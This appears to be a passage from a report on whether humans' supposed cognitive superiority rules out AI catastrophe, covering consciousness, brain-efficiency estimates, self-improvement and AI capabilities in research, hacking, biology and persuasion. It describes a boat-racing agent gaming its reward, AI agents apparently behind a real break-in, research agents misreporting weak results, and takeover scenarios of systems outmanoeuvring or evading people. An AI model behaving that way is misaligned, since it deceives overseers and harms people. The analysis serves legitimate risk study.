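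The philosopher Paul Thagard attacked substrate independence in 2022 on more practical grounds.

1. Any real system needs energy to process information.
2. How a system obtains and uses energy depends on its material.
3. So information processing depends on material.
4. So substrate independence is false.

Thagard concedes that this is not a strict proof, because if A depends on B and B depends on C, A need not depend on C. By "A depends on B" he means that changes in B cause important changes in A. In that sense his conclusion is true but modest. For example, a lorry's range and running costs depend on whether it uses diesel or electricity, but either kind can deliver the same load.

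The argument is stronger where time or energy use decides whether something works at all. An animal that takes too long to recognise a predator gets eaten, and the owners of a computer will scrap it if they cannot afford the electricity. These limits on what is feasible shift as hardware improves or owners become willing to pay more. Thagard does not think AI is impossible, and suggests that engineers might achieve it while ignoring how human minds work. He is more doubtful that computers could be conscious or that people could survive by uploading their minds.

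### Consciousness and staying alive

Seth has a biological reason to doubt that computers could be conscious. Engineers separate software from hardware so that a program gives the same results on any suitable machine, but he sees no such division in the brain. Some neurons signal with nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes instead of travelling along a fixed connection. Neurons also seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of chemicals that would damage them, so the firing that looks like computation would also help keep the cell alive.

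Seth's positive case begins with the theory that the brain perceives by prediction. It constantly guesses what is causing the signals from the senses and corrects the guess when the signals do not fit. It also predicts signals from inside the body, such as those about blood pressure, mainly to keep the body in a state in which it can survive. Seth thinks this helps to explain why emotions feel good or bad. Even a single cell stays alive by continually rebuilding its own parts, unlike a car factory, which makes cars but not itself. He infers that probably only living things are conscious, though not all of them, and that a living thing need not be carbon-based.

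Feeling is plausibly linked to survival in animals, but that link may explain only why evolution made animals conscious. Something with a different history might be conscious for other reasons. Seth also points out that every system known to be conscious is alive, but every such system is also carbon-based, and he does not consider carbon essential. He treats life differently because of the theory about prediction and self-maintenance, parts of which scientists still dispute. He acknowledges that his case "is not watertight".

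*Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* observes that biologists now explain what living things do without supposing one large mystery behind it, which makes life a less attractive foundation for a theory of mind. Someone who says that consciousness needs life therefore has to specify which activities of living things it needs. A robot that monitored its own energy and repaired its own damage would share some of these activities with an animal. If those were the important ones, engineers could build a conscious machine without growing any tissue.

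Seth is less sceptical about intelligence. He thinks digital simulations might never reproduce some biological abilities. But he accepts that a good enough simulation of an intelligent process can itself be intelligent, because intelligence is about doing things.

### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

Chalmers believes that a machine with the right organisation would be conscious. He points out that nobody can explain how silicon could produce experience, but nobody can explain how neurons do it either. He then asks what would happen if tiny devices gradually replaced the neurons in someone's brain.

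Each device attaches to a neuron, learns how it responds to every combination of signals, and replaces it. After the first replacement, the neighbouring neurons receive the same signals at the same times as before, so they respond as before. The patient notices no change and says so. The same is true after the second replacement, and after 43 billion, when half her neurons are gone. When all 86 billion have been replaced, she still recognises her friends, makes the same kind of jokes and says that she is conscious. One of the following must have happened to her consciousness.

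- It vanished suddenly. One particular neuron then made the difference between a full inner life and none. Since the devices could also replace that neuron piece by piece, a single tiny part of it might have made all the difference, which is very hard to believe.
- It faded. At the halfway stage she might have seen only shades of grey. Yet she would still have sorted red tomatoes from green ones and sincerely insisted that they looked as bright as ever. She would have been badly wrong about her own experience while her reasoning worked perfectly.
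- It stayed. Chalmers finds this by far the most plausible, and concludes that silicon can support consciousness.

The philosopher Ned Block objects that this assumes what Chalmers needs to prove. The devices send the same signals to her mouth as her neurons would have sent, so she would say "nothing has changed" whether or not it was true. If consciousness depends on living neurons, we should expect hers to fade, and she might not notice. People can be this wrong about their own experience. Some patients blinded by damage to the visual parts of the brain insist that they can see. But they also walk into furniture and invent explanations for it, whereas the woman with the devices makes no mistakes that anyone could detect. Chalmers can fairly say that this makes her case stranger than theirs, but it doesn't make her case impossible.

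A more damaging objection is that no such device could exist. Chalmers openly assumes that it could, but Seth reports that the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao doubt this. A substitute for a neuron would have to respond to nitric oxide at an unmanageable number of places, and to electric fields, exact timing and the cell's supply of energy. If it responded wrongly, the patient's behaviour would change, and a change in her consciousness would no longer be puzzling.

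An engineer could answer that the substitute need not be exact, because real neurons are noisy. The engineer could also add sensors for whatever else matters, but each addition would make the device more like a cell. If only something very like a living cell could replace a neuron, the experiment would not show that silicon can be conscious. Nobody knows how close to a cell the device would have to be, so the argument supports substrate independence only for people who already expect the replacement to work.

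Even if the argument works, it concerns machines that copy the organisation of a brain in detail. Today's chatbots don't, so someone could accept the argument and still doubt that any of them is conscious.

### What each argument denies

The main arguments about living tissue take different positions on whether a machine could behave as people do, understand and be conscious.

| Argument | Human-like behaviour | Understanding | Consciousness |
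|---|---|---|---|
| Searle's Chinese room | Assumed to be perfect | A program is not enough | A program is not enough, in his later work |
| Thagard on energy | Possible, perhaps by methods unlike the brain's | Left open | Doubtful |
| Seth on living systems | Possible for many abilities, perhaps not all | Left open, but may need a body | Unlikely in a digital computer |
| Chalmers's replacement | Assumed to be unchanged | Not discussed separately | Present if the organisation is the same |

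None of the sceptics in the table claims to have shown that computers cannot behave intelligently. The first column matters most for danger, which is why Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. Suppose someone pushes a note into the Chinese room asking for a way to break into a bank's computers. Searle follows his book and returns a program that works. The bank loses its money even though he understood neither the request nor the reply.

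### Whether goals require consciousness

Searle thought his view was reassuring. He argued in a 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI, that a malicious machine is a threat only if its malice is real, and that real malice requires consciousness. The computer scientist Mark Bishop has also used the Chinese room to argue against fears of superintelligent machines. Landgrebe and Smith take a similar position for different reasons, saying that machines will never have a will.

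Whether a machine without consciousness can have goals of its own depends on what "goal" means. If a goal is a felt desire, an unconscious machine has none. But a system can also have a goal in the sense that it steers towards a result and changes course when something gets in the way. A heat-seeking missile has a goal of this kind, and it endangers a pilot even though it feels no desire to hit the plane. A superintelligent system with such a goal could do great harm without malice if people were an obstacle to the result it was pursuing.

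"Its own" could also mean that the goal did not come from the designers. Seth notes that an animal's goals usually arise from within, whereas people give AI systems theirs. He suggests that machines may be capable only of a weak kind of agency, which depends on how an observer describes them. That might be a real difference, but a machine can still end up pursuing something nobody intended, whether or not it feels anything. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted it to win races, but they rewarded it for points. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets as they reappeared. Its boat kept catching fire and it did not finish the course, but it scored more than human players typically did.

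Seth worries that a conscious machine might have interests beyond those its designers gave it, which would make it harder to keep its behaviour in line with what people want. He does not infer that unconscious AI is safe. It might avoid this source of conflict, but its goals could still be badly chosen.

A better argument from consciousness to safety is that some abilities may depend on consciousness, so an unconscious machine would be less capable and therefore less dangerous. Seth mentions some candidates, such as adapting quickly to new situations, judging the limits of one's own knowledge, and learning from a few examples. AI has had trouble with all of these, and in people they seem closely connected to consciousness. Searle's argument cannot support this idea, because his Chinese room already behaves perfectly. The idea is a prediction about behaviour, so experiments can count against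 it. GPT-6 Astra's score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 already counts against it to some extent, because unless Astra is conscious, a system can learn the rules of a new game without being conscious.

### How consciousness could still matter

People's beliefs about machine consciousness could affect how dangerous AI is, even if no machine is conscious. Seth expects many AI systems to seem conscious, and compares the impression to an optical illusion that persists after people know the truth. Someone who feels that a chatbot cares about them may follow its bad advice or tell it things they would otherwise keep private. People who felt this way about a dangerous system might also hesitate to switch it off. Failing to recognise that a machine was conscious would also be a serious mistake, because the machine might suffer without anyone noticing, and shutting it down or altering its goals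 could wrong it.

Whether computers can be conscious also affects how bad some catastrophes would be. Some people might regret the end of humanity less if the machines that replaced us led rich and happy lives. If consciousness needs a living body, digital successors would experience nothing, even if they went on running factories and proving theorems.

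## The claim that brains are the more efficient hardware

The last version of the claim that brains are superior is that they do more computation than computers for the same energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts. The claim is probably true of today's computers, though nobody knows how large the difference is. The engineer Jacob Cannell infers from it that machine intelligence is unlikely to far surpass ours suddenly. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made the same comparison and became more afraid of AI.

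### Counting the brain's operations

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many operations a second would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a brain can do. Nobody can simply count the brain's own operations, because a brain does not do arithmetic the way a chip does. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. An engineer can work out how many bricks would do the steel's job, but a cleverer design might need fewer.

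His main estimate starts from the signals between neurons. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse, called a spike, to its synapses, the junctions where it meets other neurons. Each spike that reaches a synapse makes the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire.

1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in total.
2. An average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses every second.
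3. A computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to work out the effect of each spike. In the simplest model it adds one number to a running total. The higher figure allows for complications, such as the way the effect fades over time.
4. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Many earlier estimates assumed that neurons fire about 100 times a second. Some can fire that fast, but the brain does not have enough energy for neurons to average that rate. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that even 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

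The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. A simple model of a neuron takes about 10,000 operations a second and a standard detailed one takes about a million, so 10¹¹ neurons would need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith expects learning to fit within the same range and the brain's other signals, which are mostly slower or rarer, to add little.

He concludes that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He also took programs that partly reproduce what one part of the brain does, and scaled up their computation to the whole brain. Scaling up from image-recognition programs gives 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and scaling up from models of the retina gives 10¹² to 10²⁰. These ranges are too wide to confirm the main estimate. Neuroscientists cannot yet measure how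 a neuron in a living brain turns its inputs into spikes, so the uncertainty will not go away soon.

### How complicated one neuron is

The most striking evidence for a higher figure comes from *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), in which Beniaguev, Segev and London trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, what a large neuron from the brain's cortex would do. A network needed five to eight layers to imitate that one cell. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021) presented the finding as a measure of how far behind AI is. But the cell was a computer model, as Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) makes clear, and a living neuron could be more complicated or have details that do not matter.

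Carlsmith calculated what the result would imply for the whole brain, using the seven-layer network in a 2020 preprint by Beniaguev, Segev and London. That network performs about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations to imitate one second of the neuron's activity. If every neuron took as many, imitating the whole brain would take 2 × 10²¹ operations a second, two million times Carlsmith's central figure.

There are good reasons to think this figure is too high. Beniaguev and colleagues say that a smaller network might be enough. Their network also predicts the exact timing of every spike and the voltage inside the cell, and the brain may not depend on such detail. Most of the difficulty came from one kind of receptor, called NMDA. When the team removed its special behaviour from the simulated cell, a network with a single layer between input and output was enough. The simulated cell is also not typical. It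 had more than a thousand inputs, while about four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with only a few inputs.

Carlsmith adds that the computation needed to predict something does not show how much that thing can compute. Forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, even though a hurricane cannot do a supercomputer's work. To avoid this problem, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a single living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that neurons are far more powerful than simple models imply. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that the test would work.

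### A data centre and a brain

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues reported in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025) that the leading AI cluster had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts of power. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the cluster can perform about 2 × 10²⁰. That equals 200,000 brains on Carlsmith's central estimate, but 300 megawatts could run 15 million brains at 20 watts each, which would make the brain 75 times as efficient. The table shows how much this ratio depends on the estimate.

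| Operations a second needed to match a brain | Brains the cluster equals | Power to match one brain | Yearly electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 20 million | 15 watts | $13 |
| 10¹⁵ | 200,000 | 1.5 kilowatts | $1,300 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2,000 | 150 kilowatts | $130,000 |
| 10²¹ | One-fifth of a brain | 1,500 megawatts | $1.3 billion |

In the first row the computer is slightly more efficient than the brain, so it is not certain that brains do more with their energy. The comparison overstates the computer's efficiency, because chips seldom reach their top speed and often wait for data from memory. It also overstates the brain's efficiency, because it leaves out the body that a brain needs to work. A resting person uses about 100 watts in total, and counting all of that power reduces the brain's advantage in the second row from 75 times to 15.

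Clusters have grown since then. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) lists Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts, enough to power 47 million brains. If its chips did only as much computation per watt as those of the 2025 cluster, it would match about 630,000 brains on the central estimate. Newer chips generally do more computation per watt.

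### Cannell's argument against a sudden leap

Cannell thinks we can use the brain's efficiency to judge how suddenly AI could overtake people. He made this argument in *Brain Efficiency*, a post on the online forum LessWrong (Cannell, 2022).

1. Engineers can make chips more efficient only until they reach physical limits.
2. If the brain were a million times less efficient than those limits allow, engineers who had matched it could still improve their hardware a millionfold. That might take two decades at the usual pace, but an AI working on its own hardware could do it much faster.
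3. In fact the brain is already close to the limits for any practical computer.
4. So by the time AI matches the brain, chips will have little room left for improvement, and a sudden leap is unlikely.

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023) directs this claim at the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to cause human extinction. It argues against a scenario in which a human-level system rewrites its own code, far surpasses people within hours or days, and then kills everyone with microscopic machines. Yudkowsky had written that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows.

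The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the relevant law in 1961. Erasing a bit means putting a component into a fixed state, such as 0, whether it held a 0 or a 1 before. The basic laws of physics do not destroy information, so the record of the old value has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the surroundings as heat. The minimum energy for each erased bit is

E = *k*T ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts would pay for nearly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

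If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, each operation uses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or seven million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. An operation such as multiplying two 8-digit binary numbers may involve erasing 16 bits, in which case the brain uses about 400,000 times the minimum, which is close to Yudkowsky's figure.

Cannell replies that no practical computer could get near Landauer's minimum. At that energy, heat would constantly flip bits at random, and he thinks reliable bits need about 50 times as much. Sending signals along wires takes energy too. He also treats a synapse as an analog device that represents a number by how many charged particles move, so it needs a great many particles to be precise. He puts the minimum for one precise analog multiplication at about 10⁻¹⁵ joules. A brain that did 10¹⁵ of these a second would need at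 least 1 watt, so on his figures the 20 watts it uses are at most about 20 times the practical minimum.

A LessWrong user called DaemonicSigil disputed each of these points in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). A reliable bit needs more energy to hold its value, but a machine can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Moving information doesn't have to use energy either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. And a computer doesn't have to multiply with analog signals. Landauer's minimum for digital multiplication is thousands of times lower than Cannell's figure.

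Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which turn the energy of each bit into heat, and conceded that he should have said "limits for conventional computation". He doubts that reversible computers, which recover that energy, will be practical soon. His claim is now a forecast about engineering, which is reasonable over days or months but much weaker over decades, especially if AI systems are helping with the research.

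### Better software and bigger machines

Even if the hardware could not improve at all, an AI might learn to use it better. Rewriting a program can greatly reduce the number of operations it needs, even though the chip is no more efficient. People's brains all run on about the same power, yet a great mathematician can solve problems that almost no one else can. Ability can therefore differ a lot at the same energy use.

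Cannell thinks there is also little room for a sudden gain in software. He argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023) that evolution searched for hundreds of millions of years and kept arriving at similar solutions, and that researchers have now rediscovered them in neural networks. Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Cannell replies that it used 5,000 specialised chips and played far more games than any person could in a lifetime, so it did not learn more from each game than people do.

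That is a good answer about AlphaZero, but evolution searched only among methods that slow cells can carry out. Neurons can perform perhaps 100 steps in sequence each second, while a chip can perform a billion. There may be good methods that need long chains of fast steps, which no animal could have used. Cannell counters that modern chips get most of their power from doing many things at once, as brains do. He most needs to rule out a sudden leap in software, but he admits that his case about software is "softer and less quantitative" than his case about hardware.

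An AI could also take over more chips. In 2023 Cannell estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which could together perform about 10²⁶ operations in a day. He thought training a human-level system would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and each further step up in ability perhaps ten times more. A week on every chip in the world might be enough for three steps at the lower figure, but would not be enough for one at the higher figure.

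This limit is already out of date. By 2025 a single cluster had a fifth as many chips as Cannell allowed for the whole world, and Colossus 2 uses three times as much power as that cluster did. He expected the limit to change, but argued that each year without a leap also gives people stronger AI tools for resisting one.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected more simply in the discussion under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory, and it would not matter much if that brain used energy no better than ours. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and live on what one person eats, but a data centre has neither restriction. Another user, Vaniver, compared birds with jets. A bird may fly further per calorie, but a jet is faster and carries hundreds of people.

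The world's electricity supply limits how many human-level AI systems could run, but the limit is high. According to a calculation in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), the whole supply could run about 250 million of them at 20 kilowatts each. Even 1% of it could run 2.5 million. At the power in the table's second row, the same electricity could run 13 times as many.

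Cannell writes that AI is obviously dangerous and that, if it causes human extinction, it will probably do so by slowly outcompeting people in the economy. If he is right to doubt sudden leaps, people can find out that a system has harmful goals while they are still able to correct it. A leap within days might give them only one attempt to do so.

### Hinton on copying

The brain's efficiency advantage is greatest in training. A brain that runs on 20 watts for 30 years uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, while a 300-megawatt cluster that trained a model for 100 days would use 720 million, or about 137,000 times as much. But the developer can copy the model after training it once, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning.

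Hinton came to see this difference as decisive. In his last years at Google, he looked for ways to run neural networks on analog hardware, which would need far less energy. He left the company in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. By then he had concluded that what makes digital computers waste energy also gives them a great advantage.

A digital chip uses enough power to make every signal clearly a 0 or a 1, so programs can move from one chip to another. An analog device can save energy by using the peculiarities of its own components, as the brain does, but what it learns then works only in that device. If someone copied the strengths of one person's synapses into another person's brain, they would be useless, because the second person's neurons have different connections and respond differently. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the knowledge dies with the hardware.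 A digital model can start again on a new machine from a stored copy of its weights.

Identical copies can also pool what they learn. Suppose a thousand copies of a model each train on different documents and calculate how their weights should change. The computers average the changes and apply the result to every copy, so each copy benefits from all the documents. Developers already train large models this way. Hinton gives it as the reason a chatbot can hold thousands of times more knowledge than any one person.

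People have to share knowledge through language, which is much slower than sharing weight changes between copies of a model. If a sentence takes four seconds to say and carries 100 bits of information, a teacher talking nonstop for 50 years would convey about 4 × 10¹⁰ bits. Copies of a model with a trillion 8-bit weights exchange 200 times as much each time they share a full set of changes. This comparison exaggerates the models' advantage, because most of those bits carry very little knowledge and one good book can teach millions of readers. Models also need far more examples than people do, although sharing makes up for some of this inefficiency. Cannell estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 learned from perhaps a thousand human lifetimes' worth of text and still lacked much of an expert's ability to reason about new problems.

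Hinton's comparison explains how machines could come to know much more than people even if brains remain the better hardware. It does not show that such machines would be hostile, but he has other reasons for expecting trouble. For example, he fears that AI systems will compete for computing power and that the ones most determined to acquire it will win. Copying would make that danger worse, since a successful system could spread quickly and survive the destruction of any one machine. The copies would also share the same faults.

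### When energy limits the danger

As Thagard points out, a machine must be affordable to be of practical use, and the table shows when this matters. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, the electricity costs $1,300 a year, far less than a wage. The chips cost more than the electricity, and one chip does not have enough memory to hold a model the size of a brain. Cannell proposes connecting about a thousand chips, which could then run about a thousand copies of the model at once. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, the electricity costs about as much as a well-paid professional. Companies would reserve such a system for their most valuable work, and an army or a criminal group with enough money might do the same.

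Energy would keep human-level AI out of reach for now only at around 10²¹, where a 300-megawatt cluster could not match even one person. Even then, the limit would apply only to systems that needed as much computation as a detailed copy of a brain. Companies already serve many users at once from large data centres, so each copy of a model must use a small fraction of the total power. If a system can write software or prove a theorem on that fraction, the energy needed to imitate every neuron does not limit the harm it could do with those skills.

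Computers' inefficiency has one clear benefit for safety. As long as the most capable systems need hundreds of megawatts, only a few organisations can train them, and a government can find the buildings and cut off the power. If engineers matched the brain's efficiency, a human-level system could run on less electricity than a laptop charger supplies, and controlling who had one would be much harder.

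## Whether a catastrophe requires machines that match the human mind

Even if the superiority premise is true and no computer ever matches the human mind, that rules out an existential catastrophe from AI only if causing one requires a machine that does match it. This requirement is step 3 of the argument for safety, and the computer scientist Mark Bishop rejects it. He agrees with Searle and Penrose that computers cannot equal the mind, but he thinks AI may threaten humanity's future.

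### Autonomous weapons

*Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* (Bishop, 2014) responds to Stephen Hawking's warning that AI might redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate and leave people behind. Bishop thinks this will not happen because, in his view, computers lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight. He relies on Searle's Chinese room for understanding, on Penrose for mathematical insight, and on his own argument, "Dancing with Pixies", for consciousness. He argues that if a robot had conscious sensations as it interacted with the world, consciousness would have to be everywhere, even in a cup of tea. He concludes that anyone who finds this unbelievable should also reject machine consciousness.

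Bishop still thought Hawking was right about the danger, because a machine can fight without any of these things. His main concern was weapons that can attack without human intervention. If two countries deployed poorly designed weapons of this kind against each other, they could quickly turn a tense situation into a disaster. A program would follow its rules even when a person might suspect a false alarm. Bishop calls this "artificial stupidity", and he thinks the machines are dangerous because they are unlike human minds.

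Simple programs can escalate in this way even when nobody intends it. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price slightly below the other's, while the other program set its price about 27% above the first. So each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and the higher one passed $23 million before anybody intervened.

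Bishop's example shows that step 3 is not a safe assumption, but it does not show that such a disaster is likely. A war between automated weapons would threaten humanity's survival only if it led to the use of something like nuclear weapons, and governments can reduce that danger by requiring a person to approve any launch. Most warnings about AI are instead about systems that outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop them. Someone could accept Bishop's point about weapons and still hope that the superiority premise rules out a takeover by such systems.

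### An ability that improves itself

Chalmers usually states his argument for superintelligence in terms of intelligence, but he also gives a version that does not mention it. This version needs only two abilities, G and H. G helps a system build other systems with more G. H is an ability that people care about and that increases when G increases enough. For example, G could be skill at programming, and H could be skill at science or weapons design. If people can build systems with more G than they have, and nothing interrupts the process, G will rise far above the human level and H will rise with it.

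Suppose each generation of systems is 10% better at programming than the generation that built it. After 49 generations, the systems are more than 100 times as good as the people who started the process. H may grow more slowly than G. If a hundredfold gain in H requires a thousandfold gain in G, reaching it takes 73 generations.

A uniquely human ability would stop this process of self-improvement only if programming, or every dangerous ability, depended on it. Writing good software does not obviously require seeing that a Gödel sentence is true. Chalmers allows that the process could begin with a system well below the human level overall, as long as it could improve itself. However, he knows of no clear example of a self-improving system other than people.

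Chalmers admits that nobody knows how closely different abilities go together. He finds it more plausible that scientific skill would grow with programming skill than that happiness would. But programming skill and scientific skill need not grow in the same system. A program that knew little chemistry might still design another that was excellent at it.

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that ordinary AI can never lead to superintelligence, because a system no more powerful than a Turing machine can never create one that is. Chalmers replied that how intelligent a system is does not depend on which class of functions it can compute. If human minds are computable, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class, and nothing suggests that Einstein was near the top of it. Someone who accepts the superiority premise would exclude Einstein from the class, but the same point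 holds for chess programs, since the weak programs of the 1950s and those that now beat every human player are all ordinary computer programs. Chalmers adds that a computer able to control physical equipment might build a machine that goes beyond Turing's limits, if the brain's physics allows such machines.

Scenarios in which AI takes control or kills huge numbers of people usually rely on some combination of skill in AI research, hacking, biology, persuasion and planning. A machine's lack of some human ability would prevent such a scenario only if one of these skills required that ability and no person supplied it.

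### AI research

AI research is the most natural candidate for G, because AI that was better at research could build AI that was better still. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic produced the figures itself, using its own models for the ratings.

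Independent researchers got a less impressive result when they tested whether AI could answer open-ended research questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days to work, $3,000 to spend on the model and more for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission. They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

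The agents mostly failed at judgement. They began with ideas much like the original authors', but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They asked other AI tools to review their drafts, and the tools identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

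Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But they knew these questions better than an ordinary conference reviewer would. Some AI-written papers have passed ordinary peer review. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weaker evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and report only those accepted. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review.

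Anthropic's figures are compatible with these failures. Much AI research is engineering, or consists of improving a score that a computer can check, and agents have already beaten human experts at some tasks of that kind. If good judgement about research turned out to be something only people have, AI could not improve itself without them, but it could still make them much faster. Suppose that judgement takes up a fifth of researchers' time and AI does everything else instantly. Researchers would still have to do their fifth, which they would do willingly because it is their job, so research could go at most five times as fast. That limit would prevent a runaway explosion, but five years' progress would still arrive every year.

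### Breaking into computers

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated computer networks. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model completed 16 steps on average. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and had completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10. These networks were small and undefended, and the models began with access to them. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI warned that its evidence did not show how models would perform against defended systems.

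Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a harder test that AISI has since built, called Zero Energy. The test imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research, with strong security and no deliberate way in. The models started without login details and had to obtain a scrambled form of an administrator's password. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did this in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The successful models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour.

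The test was easier in several ways than attacking a real organisation. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security staff were there to respond. Some Windows protections were off, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

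In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed a break-in to its systems. OpenAI then found that AI agents it had been testing were probably responsible.

This evidence counts against the idea that machines need human understanding or insight to break into computers. If people do have a special ability, it could still help them detect intruders or design safer systems. But they would be defending against attackers that work without rest and cost little to run, and one mistake may be enough to let an attacker in.

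### Biology

The argument that AI is less dangerous if it can't match the human brain is stronger in biology, because making a dangerous organism takes practical laboratory work as well as knowledge. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners with such work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. The participants spent eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

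Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but people with AI tended to get further before they failed. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, and it doesn't show how much today's stronger models would help.

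AI makes a much bigger difference to the parts of biology that people can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI answered difficult biology problems 4.16 times as accurately as beginners with only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports AISI's finding that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus.

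In the laboratory trial, more than half of each group kept cells alive and growing, which the researchers had expected to be harder. Beginners struggled much more with assembling DNA and producing the virus. The AI models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for assembly, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. These barriers are real, but they have little to do with the superiority premise. Nobody has suggested that this work depends on non-computable physics, and many trained biologists can already do it. A skilled person who wanted to cause harm could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge and do the laboratory work themselves.

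### Persuasion

Persuasion seems especially likely to depend on understanding other people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments totalling almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much further their opinions moved than those of people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

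| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of paid research, and practice against the AI | 9.7 |
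| AI | Instructions to persuade by giving information | About 13 |

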